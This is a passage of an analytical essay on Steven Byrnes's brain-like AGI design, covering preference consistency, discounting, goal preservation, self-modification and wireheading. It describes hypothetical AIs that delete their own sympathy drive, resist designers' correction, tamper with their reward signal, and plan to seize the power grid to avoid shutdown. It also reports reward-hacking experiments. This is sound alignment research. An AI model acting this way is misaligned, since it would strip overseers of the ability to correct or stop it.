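Byrnes expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too. A model of the world is so complicated that there are only a limited number of efficient ways to get answers from it, and he expects some of the resulting errors to be impossible to fix in the source code. But he thinks a clever AGI would tend to remove the cycles it noticed, as clever people do. People who notice that two of their preferences conflict can usually find a way to satisfy both better, so they get into the habit of looking for such conflicts. He compares this to traders who make a market's prices more consistent by looking for mismatches to profit from.

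This habit would make the AGI more consistent, but it wouldn't settle which ranking the AGI ends up with. The winner can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three choices:

| Choice reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| B over A | A, C, B |
| C over B | B, A, C |
| A over C | C, B, A |

Each set comes first in one of these rankings. Two AGIs with the same drives and the same cycle could therefore settle on different rankings if they happened to reconsider different choices. Some cycles might also survive because, as Byrnes says, they are harder to notice.

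### Drives with different time horizons

Time can reverse a preference as well. Suppose curiosity has a discount factor of 0.5 per day and sympathy has one of 0.9. The AGI can't ask for permission, and the colleague always finds out five days after a reading. On Monday, while the notebook is locked away, the AGI considers reading it on Tuesday:

5 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.9⁶ = −1.75

It decides not to. On Tuesday, with the notebook on the desk, the score for reading it immediately is

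5 − 8 × 0.9⁵ = +0.28

so the AGI reads it. Nothing has changed except the date. Waiting a day halves the value of the discovery but takes only a tenth off the value of the distress, so reading looks worse from a distance.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly this can turn out. An agent chooses between work and play every day. Play gives 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds up the two values, its possible plans score as follows:

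| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that designers can't generally avoid this with a better formula if the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. When goals can have different discount factors, no method of combining them meets all of his conditions. The combined preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and they must rank two options equally if the options are equally good by every goal. The agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow must match the ones it will have tomorrow. The method must also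 work for any set of goals and give each goal some influence.

The main step is short. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value has to be a weighted sum. Suppose two possible futures differ by Δ₁ according to the first goal and Δ₂ according to the second. One step earlier, the combined difference is

w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

If the combination has a single discount factor γ, the same difference must also be

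γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

When the options are equally good for the first goal, Δ₁ is zero, so γ must equal γ₂. When they are equally good for the second goal, γ must equal γ₁. Both can be true only if the two goals have the same discount factor.

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for one more day scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

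However, the agent's preferences on the first day then determine everything it does later. Pitis thinks this is a strong argument against requiring perfect consistency over long periods, since preferences change and later ones should count too. He suggests a compromise in which the influence of old preferences gradually fades.

An evaluator that learns from the total reward with one discount factor avoids the problem. The risk arises if designers estimate each drive separately, as Byrnes recommends, and give the drives different discount factors. They might do this to make an AGI especially patient about harm to people, for example. Byrnes also mentions that hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones, may result from how minds get answers from their world models. That could reverse a preference over time even if every drive had the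 same discount curve.

### When one reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact conditions under which a single reward can represent a set of preferences. The preferences are over histories, or sequences of events, and over lotteries between histories. There are five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
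| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | Refusing to rank two options |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The three sets of plates |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to both sides doesn't change a preference | A limit on expected distress |
| Continuity | If A ranks above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Minimising distress and using curiosity only to break ties |
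| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a discount that depends only on that event | Drives with different discount factors |

Preferences that meet all five have a value u that obeys

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is the next event, h is everything after it, r is the reward and γ is the discount. This is the same structure as the value function in reinforcement learning, except that the discount can vary with the event. The result also works in reverse, so preferences that break any of the conditions have no such reward.

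The violation of independence is the least obvious. Suppose the AGI has to learn as much as it can while keeping expected distress at or below 4 points. Reading the notebook causes 8 points of distress, so the AGI prefers to ask. Now suppose it can choose between two coin tosses. The first decides between reading and doing nothing, and the second decides between asking and doing nothing. The first has an expected distress of exactly 4 points, which the limit allows, and yields 2.5 points of curiosity on average instead of 1.5, so the AGI now prefers the gamble that includes reading. Designers would naturally want strict safety limits, but one reward can't generally represent them.

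*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also describes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One kind requires an agent to act differently in two situations, without specifying which action goes with which situation. The right action in the second situation depends on what the agent did in the first. Including that earlier choice in the description of the current situation solves the problem. A brain-like AGI could often do this because its thoughts can include memories, so this limit may matter less for it than for a simple program.

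Bowling and colleagues don't think evidence of human irrationality refutes the idea that one reward can represent a goal, because people can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. A chess player who blunders still clearly wants to win. This defence is harder to apply to Byrnes's design, because the AGI has no separate list of true preferences behind its valences. If its evaluator's rankings of the sets of plates form a cycle, there may be no fact about which set the AGI really prefers.

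### Preferences with gaps

An agent might also have no preference between two options and yet not be indifferent between them. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes someone who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. If they were indifferent, they would be willing to swap. Nobody could exploit this behaviour through a cycle of trades, but assigning a single number to each pizza can't describe it.

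Wentworth argues that a committee whose members can each veto a trade can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, including those that depend on how the agent arrived at its present situation. For example, one member might want pepperoni and another mushrooms. He suggests that humans behave roughly like such a committee. He would bet that reading a person's preferences from a full map of their brain, if that were possible, would reveal something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one.

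The notebook example shows how a committee differs from a single score. If curiosity and sympathy could each veto a change, the AGI would be willing to switch from leaving the notebook alone to asking, since curiosity gains and sympathy loses nothing. But curiosity would veto a switch from reading to asking, and sympathy would veto the reverse, so the AGI would continue with whichever it had started. Under Byrnes's weighted sum, it would always switch from reading to asking.

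Even so, seeing the AGI persist wouldn't prove that it had a committee inside. Suppose a single evaluator added 7 points to any plan the AGI had already begun. Once under way, reading would score 4, compared with 3 for switching to asking. Asking would score 10 once under way. The AGI would again carry on with whichever it had started, so a committee could describe its choices even though a single evaluator made them.

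Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They get random offers to swap their current pizza, and either can veto a swap. Wentworth blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

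They could do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up a veto. With the right probabilities, they will get anchovy as often as before, but mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, so both benefit. The pair then acts as if it had a single ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them and become more like a single agent.

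The post presents this as a sketch and lists several weaknesses. For example, the members have to agree about which offers are likely, and they think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised the related objection that the trouble comes from the short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow a different rule. For instance, a pair that expected to be offered pepperoni next could accept anchovy as a step toward it. The answer matters to Thornley's own work, since he has proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown.

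His objection seems right about the example. The pair does badly because its members judge each trade in isolation, and foresight might help as much as a contract would. Either way, the argument doesn't apply directly to the drives in Byrnes's design, which have no foresight and can't make agreements. In an AGI built to that design, the whole system would have to notice the problem, as with the plates.

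### Whether a learned desire can be an agent

Learned desires are more like separate agents than innate drives are. For example, a long-time smoker's wish to smoke and wish to quit both involve learned concepts, such as cigarettes or health, and each can lead to elaborate plans.

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which treats such desires as the basic units of human values. They make assumptions similar to Byrnes's, including that most of the cortex starts without specific content. When a baby tastes juice, the reward strengthens whatever mental activity led to the juice. Over time, this activity develops into a "shard", which becomes active in situations like those that formed it and favours plans that lead to juice. Other rewards produce other shards, and the person's behaviour results from negotiation among the active ones.

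Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* draws on psychotherapy and theories of consciousness. In his account, subagents compete to get their contents into a shared mental workspace, and some exist mainly to prevent a painful experience from happening again.

Byrnes agrees with much of this view. He quotes Sotala's image of a fine paintbrush that paints positive valence onto a concept, and he agrees that people learn many desires that can conflict. But in his design, a desire is a concept with a valence and doesn't have its own planner or copy of the world model.

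This design can still explain much of what makes the smoker look like two people. In the morning, the thought of being healthy has positive valence, so the Thought Generator comes up with a plan to throw the cigarettes away. In the evening, a craving gives positive valence to the thought of smoking, and the same Thought Generator works out which shops are still open. The smoker's full intelligence serves each desire in turn. Unpleasant thoughts tend to have negative valence, and the Thought Generator drops those, so the smoker may also avoid reading about lung disease. This can look like the desire to smoke protecting itself, but it doesn't require a desire that plans for its own survival.

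It would be more reasonable to call a desire an agent if it could plan while the person was thinking about something else. In Byrnes's design, the desire to smoke can't look for open shops while the smoker is absorbed in a film, because only the current thought can develop into a plan. The desire may still influence which thoughts come up and how good they seem. Shard theory puts more emphasis on this influence, which is one reason the two accounts can describe the same smoker so differently.

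### Parts that learn from different signals

The lasting conflict in Byrnes's design is between parts that learn from different signals, not between drives or desires. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), he argued that a capable mind needs such parts. His title alludes to the hypothesis of the computer scientist David Silver and colleagues that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and all its abilities. If reward trained a system's beliefs as well as its choices, the system could learn to believe whatever was pleasant, so its beliefs should depend instead on whether its predictions come true. But a part that learns to find appealing thoughts and a part that learns to make accurate predictions can end up working against each other.

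The Thought Generator searches for thoughts with high valence, while the Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's signals. A thorough search for high scores will also find thoughts that score well only because an assessor made a mistake. This is why Byrnes thinks people can't directly choose what gets the credit for a reward. He recalls trying not to cry when his boss yelled at him, and crying anyway because his Thought Assessors predicted that crying was appropriate.

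In the office, the AGI might keep returning to the thought that its colleague won't mind. If that thought lowers the predicted distress, reading the notebook gets a higher score, which makes the thought persist. People call this motivated reasoning. The assessors would correct the mistake after the colleague got upset, but by then the AGI would have read the notebook. An AGI whose only drive was curiosity could have the same problem by overestimating how interesting a notebook was, so having fewer drives wouldn't remove this conflict.

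### Outcomes and virtues

Some learned desires are about results, such as a world with less suffering, and others are about how to behave, such as being honest. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need both kinds, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he considers whether desires about results would gradually override the others.

Byrnes expects sympathy to produce mainly desires about results. On its own, it could lead a superintelligence to maximise pleasure by, say, strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. Byrnes's 2025 post *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a second drive, Approval Reward, that works against this in people. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, and it makes one person feel good when the other does. As a result, people want others to like them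 and what they do. In Byrnes's account, this eventually develops into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as an honest one.

Byrnes presents the dispute as a conversation between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist. The pessimist says that an AGI will find a way around its virtues to get the results it desires. For example, an AGI that wanted to maximise pleasure and also to follow social norms might slowly change the norms until they allowed its plan. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith thinks an AI's virtues needn't resemble human ones as long as they lead to safe behaviour, but he acknowledges a similar worry that an AI with long-term goals might look for the nearest strategy that its virtues don't forbid.

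The optimist replies that virtues needn't be short-sighted, because an honest AGI that respected people could notice that it was gradually manipulating them, and would object. The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted a long way without anyone planning it. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant superintelligence could look ahead. The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency, since virtues are supposed to be safe because they aren't about results. The optimist suggests that the AGI could care about the story of its whole life, including how it behaves now and what future it helps bring about.

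The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about whether virtue depends on a chance of getting caught. The pessimist notes that Byrnes imagines being found out when he is tempted to lie, whereas a superintelligence might be certain that nobody would find out. The optimist observes that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident he is right. That suggests he cares about being honest and correct, not only about other people's reactions. Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but wouldn't do so automatically.

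The optimist's most concrete argument is that extremely strong sympathy overwhelms everything else and extremely weak sympathy does nothing, so at some strength in between it should matter without taking over. Byrnes grants that nobody knows the right strength. He concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that the problem could still occur in practice.

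A simple calculation shows why the setting is hard to choose. Suppose an ordinary plan produces 10 units of pleasure and gets +20 from the AGI's pride in its virtues, while the heroin plan produces 100 units and gets −50. If sympathy has strength a, the heroin plan wins when

100a − 50 > 10a + 20

which means when a is above about 0.78. If new technology lets the same plan produce 1,000 units of pleasure, it wins when a is above about 0.07. A setting that was safe at first could become dangerous as the AGI's options improved. Designers could limit this with diminishing returns. If sympathy stopped counting pleasure beyond 50 units, the heroin plan would need a strength above 1.75, however much pleasure it produced.

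Diminishing returns wouldn't help against slow changes in the norms. If the AGI's idea of good behaviour shifted until the heroin plan also got +20 from pride, that plan would win with any positive strength of sympathy. The optimist would answer that the AGI would give a low score to changing the norms, but that depends on how the AGI thinks about what it is doing. Each small change might seem harmless by itself, and only the thought of the whole series would have negative valence.

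## How the system would judge a change to itself

Suppose the AGI finds that it can edit the file containing its sympathy drive. In Byrnes's design, it would evaluate deleting the drive the same way it evaluates any other plan, and the plan's valence would come from the values the AGI has before the edit.

People judge such changes in much the same way. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Aliens prove that they created the human race and say they meant people to eat their children, but made a mistake. They offer to insert the missing gene. People would refuse, even though anyone who had the gene would be enthusiastic about the results, because they would judge the offer by what they care about today.

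Byrnes thinks it is wrong to describe a brain-like AGI as trying to maximise its future reward, though researchers often describe reinforcement learning systems this way. He argues that the AGI can correctly predict a reward without that prediction changing its evaluator's score, just as he can predict that cocaine would be rewarding and still be indifferent to it.

### Ten choices about the notebook

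Suppose the AGI will have to choose between reading and asking ten times, and can delete its sympathy drive first. Assume that without the drive it would read every time, since reading would then bring 5 points and asking only 3. With the drive, it asks every time. Its decision depends on how it scores these two futures:

| How the AGI scores the futures | Delete the drive and read | Keep the drive and ask | Decision |
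|---|---|---|---|
| By its current values | 10 × (−3) = −30 | 10 × 3 = 30 | Keep |
| By the reward it would later receive | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 3 = 30 | Delete |
| By its current values, when angry | 10 × 3.4 = 34 | 10 × 3 = 30 | Delete |

The colleague gets upset ten times in all three versions of the edited future. A system that judges the edit by its current values counts this distress in full, but one that forecasts its own reward ignores it, because the edit would remove its penalty for distress.

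In the last row, anger has cut the weight on sympathy to 0.2. The comparison assumes that the AGI expects to calm down before the ten choices, so if it kept the drive, it would ask instead of reading the notebook. If the low weight were permanent, the AGI would read the notebook even with the drive. Both futures would then score 34, and the AGI would gain nothing from the edit. The danger is that a passing mood could lead to a lasting change that the AGI would have refused an hour later.

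The result also depends on the assumption that the edited AGI always reads. If it read k times and asked the other 10 − k times, the edited future would score 30 − 6k under the AGI's calm current values and 30 + 2k under the reward forecast. The two methods disagree whenever k is above zero. When k is zero, both give 30, so neither gives a reason to keep or delete the drive.

### What an edit can change

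How soon the AGI starts reading depends on which part of itself it edits:

| Target of the edit | When the AGI's choices change | Whether the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The drive | Gradually, as it learns from the new rewards | Yes |
| The drive's weight | At once if each drive has a separate estimate, otherwise gradually | Yes |
| The learned value function | At once | Only if later rewards don't reverse it |
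| The credit-assignment process | Not until the next time it would have learned something | Yes |

Deleting the sympathy drive stops the penalty for distress but leaves the values the AGI learned from earlier penalties. The AGI still values reading at −3 and distress at −8, so it keeps asking. It might do so indefinitely, because it would have to read the notebook to find out that reading no longer brings a penalty.

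Suppose its programmers make it read the notebook anyway. With the same learning rule as before (α = 0.5 and γ = 1), these are the values after each reading:

| Readings since the deletion | Value of reading | Value of distress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| 1 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −0.25 |

The first reading doesn't change the value of reading, because the AGI still expects the distress that follows to be worth −8. Only after the fifth reading does the value of reading exceed that of asking, which is 3. Separate estimates for each drive wouldn't remove this delay, since the sympathy estimate would also keep its old value. To make the AGI read at once, the edit would have to set the weight on the sympathy estimate to zero.

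Editing the value function, by contrast, would work immediately but wouldn't last. If the AGI changed the value of reading the notebook from −3 to +5 but kept its sympathy drive, it would start reading immediately. But the distress would lower the value to 1 after one reading and −1 after two, and the AGI would then stop. To make the new value last, it would also have to interfere with credit assignment, for example by setting its learning rate to zero. Setting the learning rate to zero would not by itself change any of the AGI's present preferences.

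These delays make some edits hard to judge. An AGI that considered only its next ten choices might correctly predict that deleting the drive would not change them. The harm would come later, once its learned aversion to upsetting people had worn away.

### The argument for goal preservation

Some researchers expect almost any advanced AI to protect its goals, whatever its design. Omohundro (2007) argued for this view in *The Basic AI Drives*. By "drives" he means tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them, rather than innate rules like Byrnes's. He assumes that an advanced system will come to represent its goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

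*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, gives his reasoning. A change to a system affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, but a small change in its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. If someone persuaded a book-loving machine to want to burn books, it would destroy what it had wanted to protect. A system that can foresee this will refuse the change.

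Omohundro gives three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function equals zero. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it expects never to use. Or a system might add a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from harming it. The last exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, could apply to the AGI, because adding a visible drive to retaliate might serve its current values if the drive prevented enough harm.

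Designers might try to prevent all this by giving a system an aversion to editing itself. Omohundro doubts this would work, because the system could build another machine to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead.

A reader of Byrnes's series concluded that a brain-like AGI would not be an exception to goal preservation. The reader had considered whether the AGI might be as indifferent to a changed reward function as Byrnes is to cocaine, since its evaluator would have no experience of one. But an AGI that values winning a game can foresee that a new reward function would make it stop trying to win, and this gives the change a negative valence. Byrnes agreed that, other things being equal, an AGI with preferences about the future would want to control its own drive weights.

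So although the AGI is indifferent to forecasts of reward, it still responds to forecasts about things it already values. In the notebook case, the thought of ten upset colleagues would affect its decision, even though the thought of future penalties might not.

The same process would protect bad values as well as good ones. Byrnes argues that someone who loves the moon wouldn't alter their own mind to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. Another reader replied that someone who already cared about the paper circle would also refuse to change, because caring about a distant rock instead would leave the paper unprotected.

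### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action consists of doing something in the world and choosing the utility function the agent will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has.

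They compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future event with the utility function it will have at that time:

E[Σₖ γᵏ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]

Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and uₖ₊₁ is the utility function the agent has chosen by then. The other two kinds use the present function, u₀, for the whole future:

E[Σₖ γᵏ u₀(hₖ)]

These two differ in what they expect to happen. An ignorant agent predicts the future as if an edit wouldn't affect its behaviour, while a realistic agent takes the effect into account. Applied to the AGI's ten choices, without discounting, the three methods give different answers:

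| Agent | Values used | Behaviour expected after deletion | Delete | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Edited | Reading | 50 | 30 |
| Ignorant | Current | Asking | 30 | 30 |
| Realistic | Current | Reading | −30 | 30 |

A hedonistic agent has an even better option than deleting sympathy. In the model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can adopt a function that gives 1 to everything. If γ = 0.9, this is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and no other plan can do better. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its goal with such a function. The program would no longer care about chess. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its new scores, and might be hard to stop.

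The ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid a bad edit, so it might delete its sympathy drive by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that any edit the realistic agent makes to itself will leave it acting as well as possible by its original utility function. In the model, every observation has some chance of occurring, so an edit that made the agent act worse after any observation would lower its expected score, and an optimal agent wouldn't choose it. They admit that it is "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by its original goals.

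Bill Hibbard published an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent edited itself only if the edit would strictly improve its score. The later result also covers edits that leave the score unchanged, such as rewriting a program without changing what it does.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless to an agent's original goal only if the agent foresees what its edits will do and judges the results by its current utility function. An agent that does both would also keep a bad goal and resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action will change it.

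### Values that keep changing

A brain-like AGI meets the second condition at any given moment, because it scores every plan with its current values. It meets the first only if it thinks through what an edit would do. If it thought of deleting the sympathy file only as a way to free some memory, it would make the ignorant agent's mistake.

Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, and by their standard credit assignment doesn't count either. A Sarsa or Q-learning agent's response to a particular situation changes as its history grows, but the agent always follows the same rule for turning its whole history into an action.

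But their proof also requires a utility function that changes only if the agent chooses to change it, and it is unclear what that would be in Byrnes's design. The learned value function changes whenever the AGI gets a surprising reward. After its first reading of the notebook, the AGI valued reading at 2.5, so it would have scored ten more readings at +25. Once it has learned fully, it scores them at −30. The theorem implies that the AGI would preserve whichever value it had when it got the chance to edit itself.

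The drives are more stable, and a realistic agent that used the current reward function as its goal would keep its sympathy drive. However, the AGI can't query its steering subsystem to find out how much reward an imagined future would bring. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains that this kind of system can learn about its reward function only by observing it in action, so it has to rely on its learned estimates.

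Byrnes compares his design to what the researcher Abram Demski calls an observation-utility agent, which evaluates plans with a function it already has, but in his design credit assignment keeps changing that function. The 2016 theorem therefore supports the prediction that the AGI would refuse many deliberate edits, but it doesn't guarantee its values will stay the same. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent whose utility function changed as it learned would want to stop learning.

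### Wireheading

The AGI could also leave its drives alone and take control of the reward signal they produce. This is called wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Some pressed it for 24 hours without stopping to eat or rest, until they collapsed.

Everitt and colleagues treat wireheading as a separate problem from self-modification, so their theorem doesn't rule it out. A chess program could keep its original utility function and still tamper with the board software so that it always reported a win. Omohundro thinks this depends on how designers define the goal. A program whose goal is to raise the number in a register that counts its wins can change the number directly, but doing so won't help a program whose goal is to win games.

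*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes between a weak wireheading drive, which makes a system want more reward, other things being equal, and a strong one, which makes it care about nothing else. Byrnes thinks the nearest human equivalent is the desire to feel good, which almost everyone has to some extent but almost nobody has as their only desire.

He expects a similar pattern in a brain-like AGI. The system might sometimes be thinking about the reward itself during credit assignment, but many other things would get credit too, especially those that came slightly earlier or already predicted the reward.

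But even a weak drive could have a large effect. Suppose each extra point of reward from a plan adds v points to the plan's score. Deleting sympathy would bring 20 extra points of reward over the ten choices, so the edited future would score −30 + 20v by the AGI's calm values. This is higher than the unedited future's 30 only if v is above 3. But an AGI that controlled the reward signal could give itself 10,000 points. Even if v were only 0.01, that would add about 100 points to the plan's score, which is more than the 60-point difference. The drive's effect would stay small only if the appeal of extra reward leveled off.

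A wireheading AGI could be dangerous, even if it seems as useless and harmless as a person in the middle of a drug high. Byrnes points out that it would make its plans before it started wireheading. It could foresee that people would shut it down and repair the fault, so a better plan might include taking control of the power grid first, or building another AI to guard the AGI.

### An evaluator that is too accurate

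Byrnes's claim that the AGI won't choose plans by the reward they would bring depends on its evaluator predicting reward imperfectly. A perfect evaluator would give deleting sympathy a score of 50 and asking a score of 30. It would give an even higher score to a plan to hack into the steering subsystem and set the reward as high as possible.

This creates a dilemma for designers, who use reward to teach the AGI what they want it to value. The AGI's desires won't match the drives they gave it if the evaluator predicts reward badly, but the AGI will want to wirehead if the predictions are perfect. More training data doesn't necessarily help, because a desire for reward itself fits any history of rewards.

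Direct experience could quickly close the gap between the value the AGI assigns to a thought and the reward that follows it. Suppose the AGI accidentally triggered a reward of 1,000 while thinking about its own reward code, a thought it had valued at zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single update would raise that value to 500.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne of the extreme case, in which an advanced agent interferes with how its reward is provided. It also cites later work by Everitt, Hutter and others, who found that an agent can lose the incentive to tamper if it optimises its current reward function. A brain-like AGI would resemble that safer design only as long as its learned values kept it from tampering to get a higher reward.

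In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes suggests judging each update to the evaluator by whether it brings the AGI closer to what its designers intended, not by whether it improves reward prediction. By that standard, an update that makes secret hacking more attractive is bad even though it is accurate. He doesn't know how to block such updates reliably. One option is to find the AGI's concept of reward and fix its value at neutral. A reader suggested leaving the reward signal out of the information the AGI gets about the world, but acknowledged that this would fail if the AGI started inspecting its own variables.

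### Experiments with changeable rewards and values

Nobody can run the notebook experiment on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tested simpler systems. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents based on language models could edit a written statement of their values each round. Agents given "openness" values started out with the best scores on programming tasks, and those given "conservation" values had the worst. When the agents could revise their values, the openness group got worse and the conservation group improved. The gap between the best and worst groups was a third of what it had been with fixed values.

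In a preliminary reading, the revised statements were longer and more specific to the task. Omohundro predicted that systems would clarify their goals, and some of the changes may have done that. But the convergence in scores suggests that the agents also lost some of what distinguished them. Because these values were text instructions, the experiment provides little evidence about how a learned evaluator would respond.

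*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports a closer test. In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid where it normally gained 1 point per step for a diamond and lost 1 for a rock. A switch changed the observed reward for a rock to +10, although the researchers still wanted diamonds. An ordinary learning agent exploited the false reward.

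The researchers then added a check that ran whenever the agent received a reward its current model hadn't predicted. The program made two temporary copies of the agent and trained one with the new experience and the other without it. It then predicted how each copy would behave and scored both with the original agent's current estimates. If the copy trained with the experience scored lower, the program discarded the experience. This procedure comes close to meeting both of Everitt and colleagues' conditions, because it predicts the effects of a change and judges them by the agent's current values.

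Across four grid tasks and three simulated-robot tasks, agents with this check did about as well as agents trained on the reward the researchers intended. Opryshko and colleagues also proved that if the current estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the check rejects any change that would reduce true performance by more than 2ε. The limit is 2ε because the check compares two estimates, and one can be too high while the other is too low.

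The agents needed to learn suitable values before they encountered the false rewards. In the grid tasks, they practised in versions where they couldn't cheat. In the task where the researchers varied the amount of practice, 300 training steps were enough in all ten runs, but with no practice the check made no difference. The check can't correct an agent that already values the wrong thing.

A simpler method that kept the reward model from practice and skipped the check also matched the intended performance in five of the seven tasks. The check therefore mattered mainly when the reward model had errors.

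The check also failed when the researchers applied it to one small learning update at a time. A single update hardly changed the agent's behaviour. By the time its behaviour changed, its estimates had changed too, and they favoured the false reward. A brain-like AGI could have the same problem. It might refuse to delete its sympathy drive in one step but accept a long series of small changes with the same effect, because it would judge each one by values that the earlier changes had altered.

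## Which drives the system would keep

An AGI could refuse every offer to delete its sympathy drive and still end up with a drive that no longer affected its behavior. The argument for goal preservation applies to what a system wants, and a drive is only one source of its wants. In a footnote to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says this kind of agent would try to preserve its current desires, not its current reward function. For example, an agent that desired reward would protect that desire while rewriting its reward function to give infinite reward.

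The AGI in the office wants its colleague not to be upset. That gives it a reason to keep its sympathy drive, because its aversion to the colleague being upset would fade without the drive. If the AGI found another way to make the aversion permanent, it would no longer need the drive.

Byrnes argues that no matter how often programmers had changed an agent's rewards, it would still have some desires about the future, and the next change could frustrate those desires.

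### Wanting to want something

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. In Byrnes's design, it is an ordinary valence that belongs to a thought about oneself. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* uses the example of an AGI whose designers want it to obey the law. "Obeying the law" is one concept and "I value obeying the law" is another, and the evaluator can give them opposite values:

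| Obeying the law | Valuing obedience to the law | What the AGI would try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Obey, and go on wanting to |
| Positive | Negative | Get rid of its wish to obey |
| Negative | Positive | Acquire a wish to obey |
| Negative | Negative | Ignore the law, and go on ignoring it |

Designers would want to prevent the self-editing in the second row and encourage the self-editing in the third. Securing the code might not be enough to prevent the unwanted kind, because an AGI that couldn't hack into itself could probably still change its values by choosing what to think about when a reward arrived, as a person might do to learn to like something they hate.

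Byrnes expects the two values to agree in most cases. Suppose an AGI wants to obey the law but has no view about that wish. The most obvious effect of the wish is to make the AGI obey, which it already wants. Since things that lead to good results tend to become desirable themselves, the AGI will probably come to value the wish too.

People, by contrast, can want candy and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. Byrnes thinks such conflicts almost always involve pride or shame about how other people see us.

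That may underestimate conflicts between ordinary desires. A smoker on a desert island could still wish the craving would go away because smoking leads to lung disease. The calm AGI likewise has reason to disapprove of what it wants when it is angry. Neither preference depends on a concern with others' approval. Byrnes allows for such cases, since he says only that people's preferences about their own desires come mostly from that concern.

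### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

That concern comes from Approval Reward. Byrnes treats it as a special case of Sympathy Reward, the human drive that makes a friend's good feelings rewarding and their bad feelings aversive. Approval Reward applies when the friend is thinking about you.

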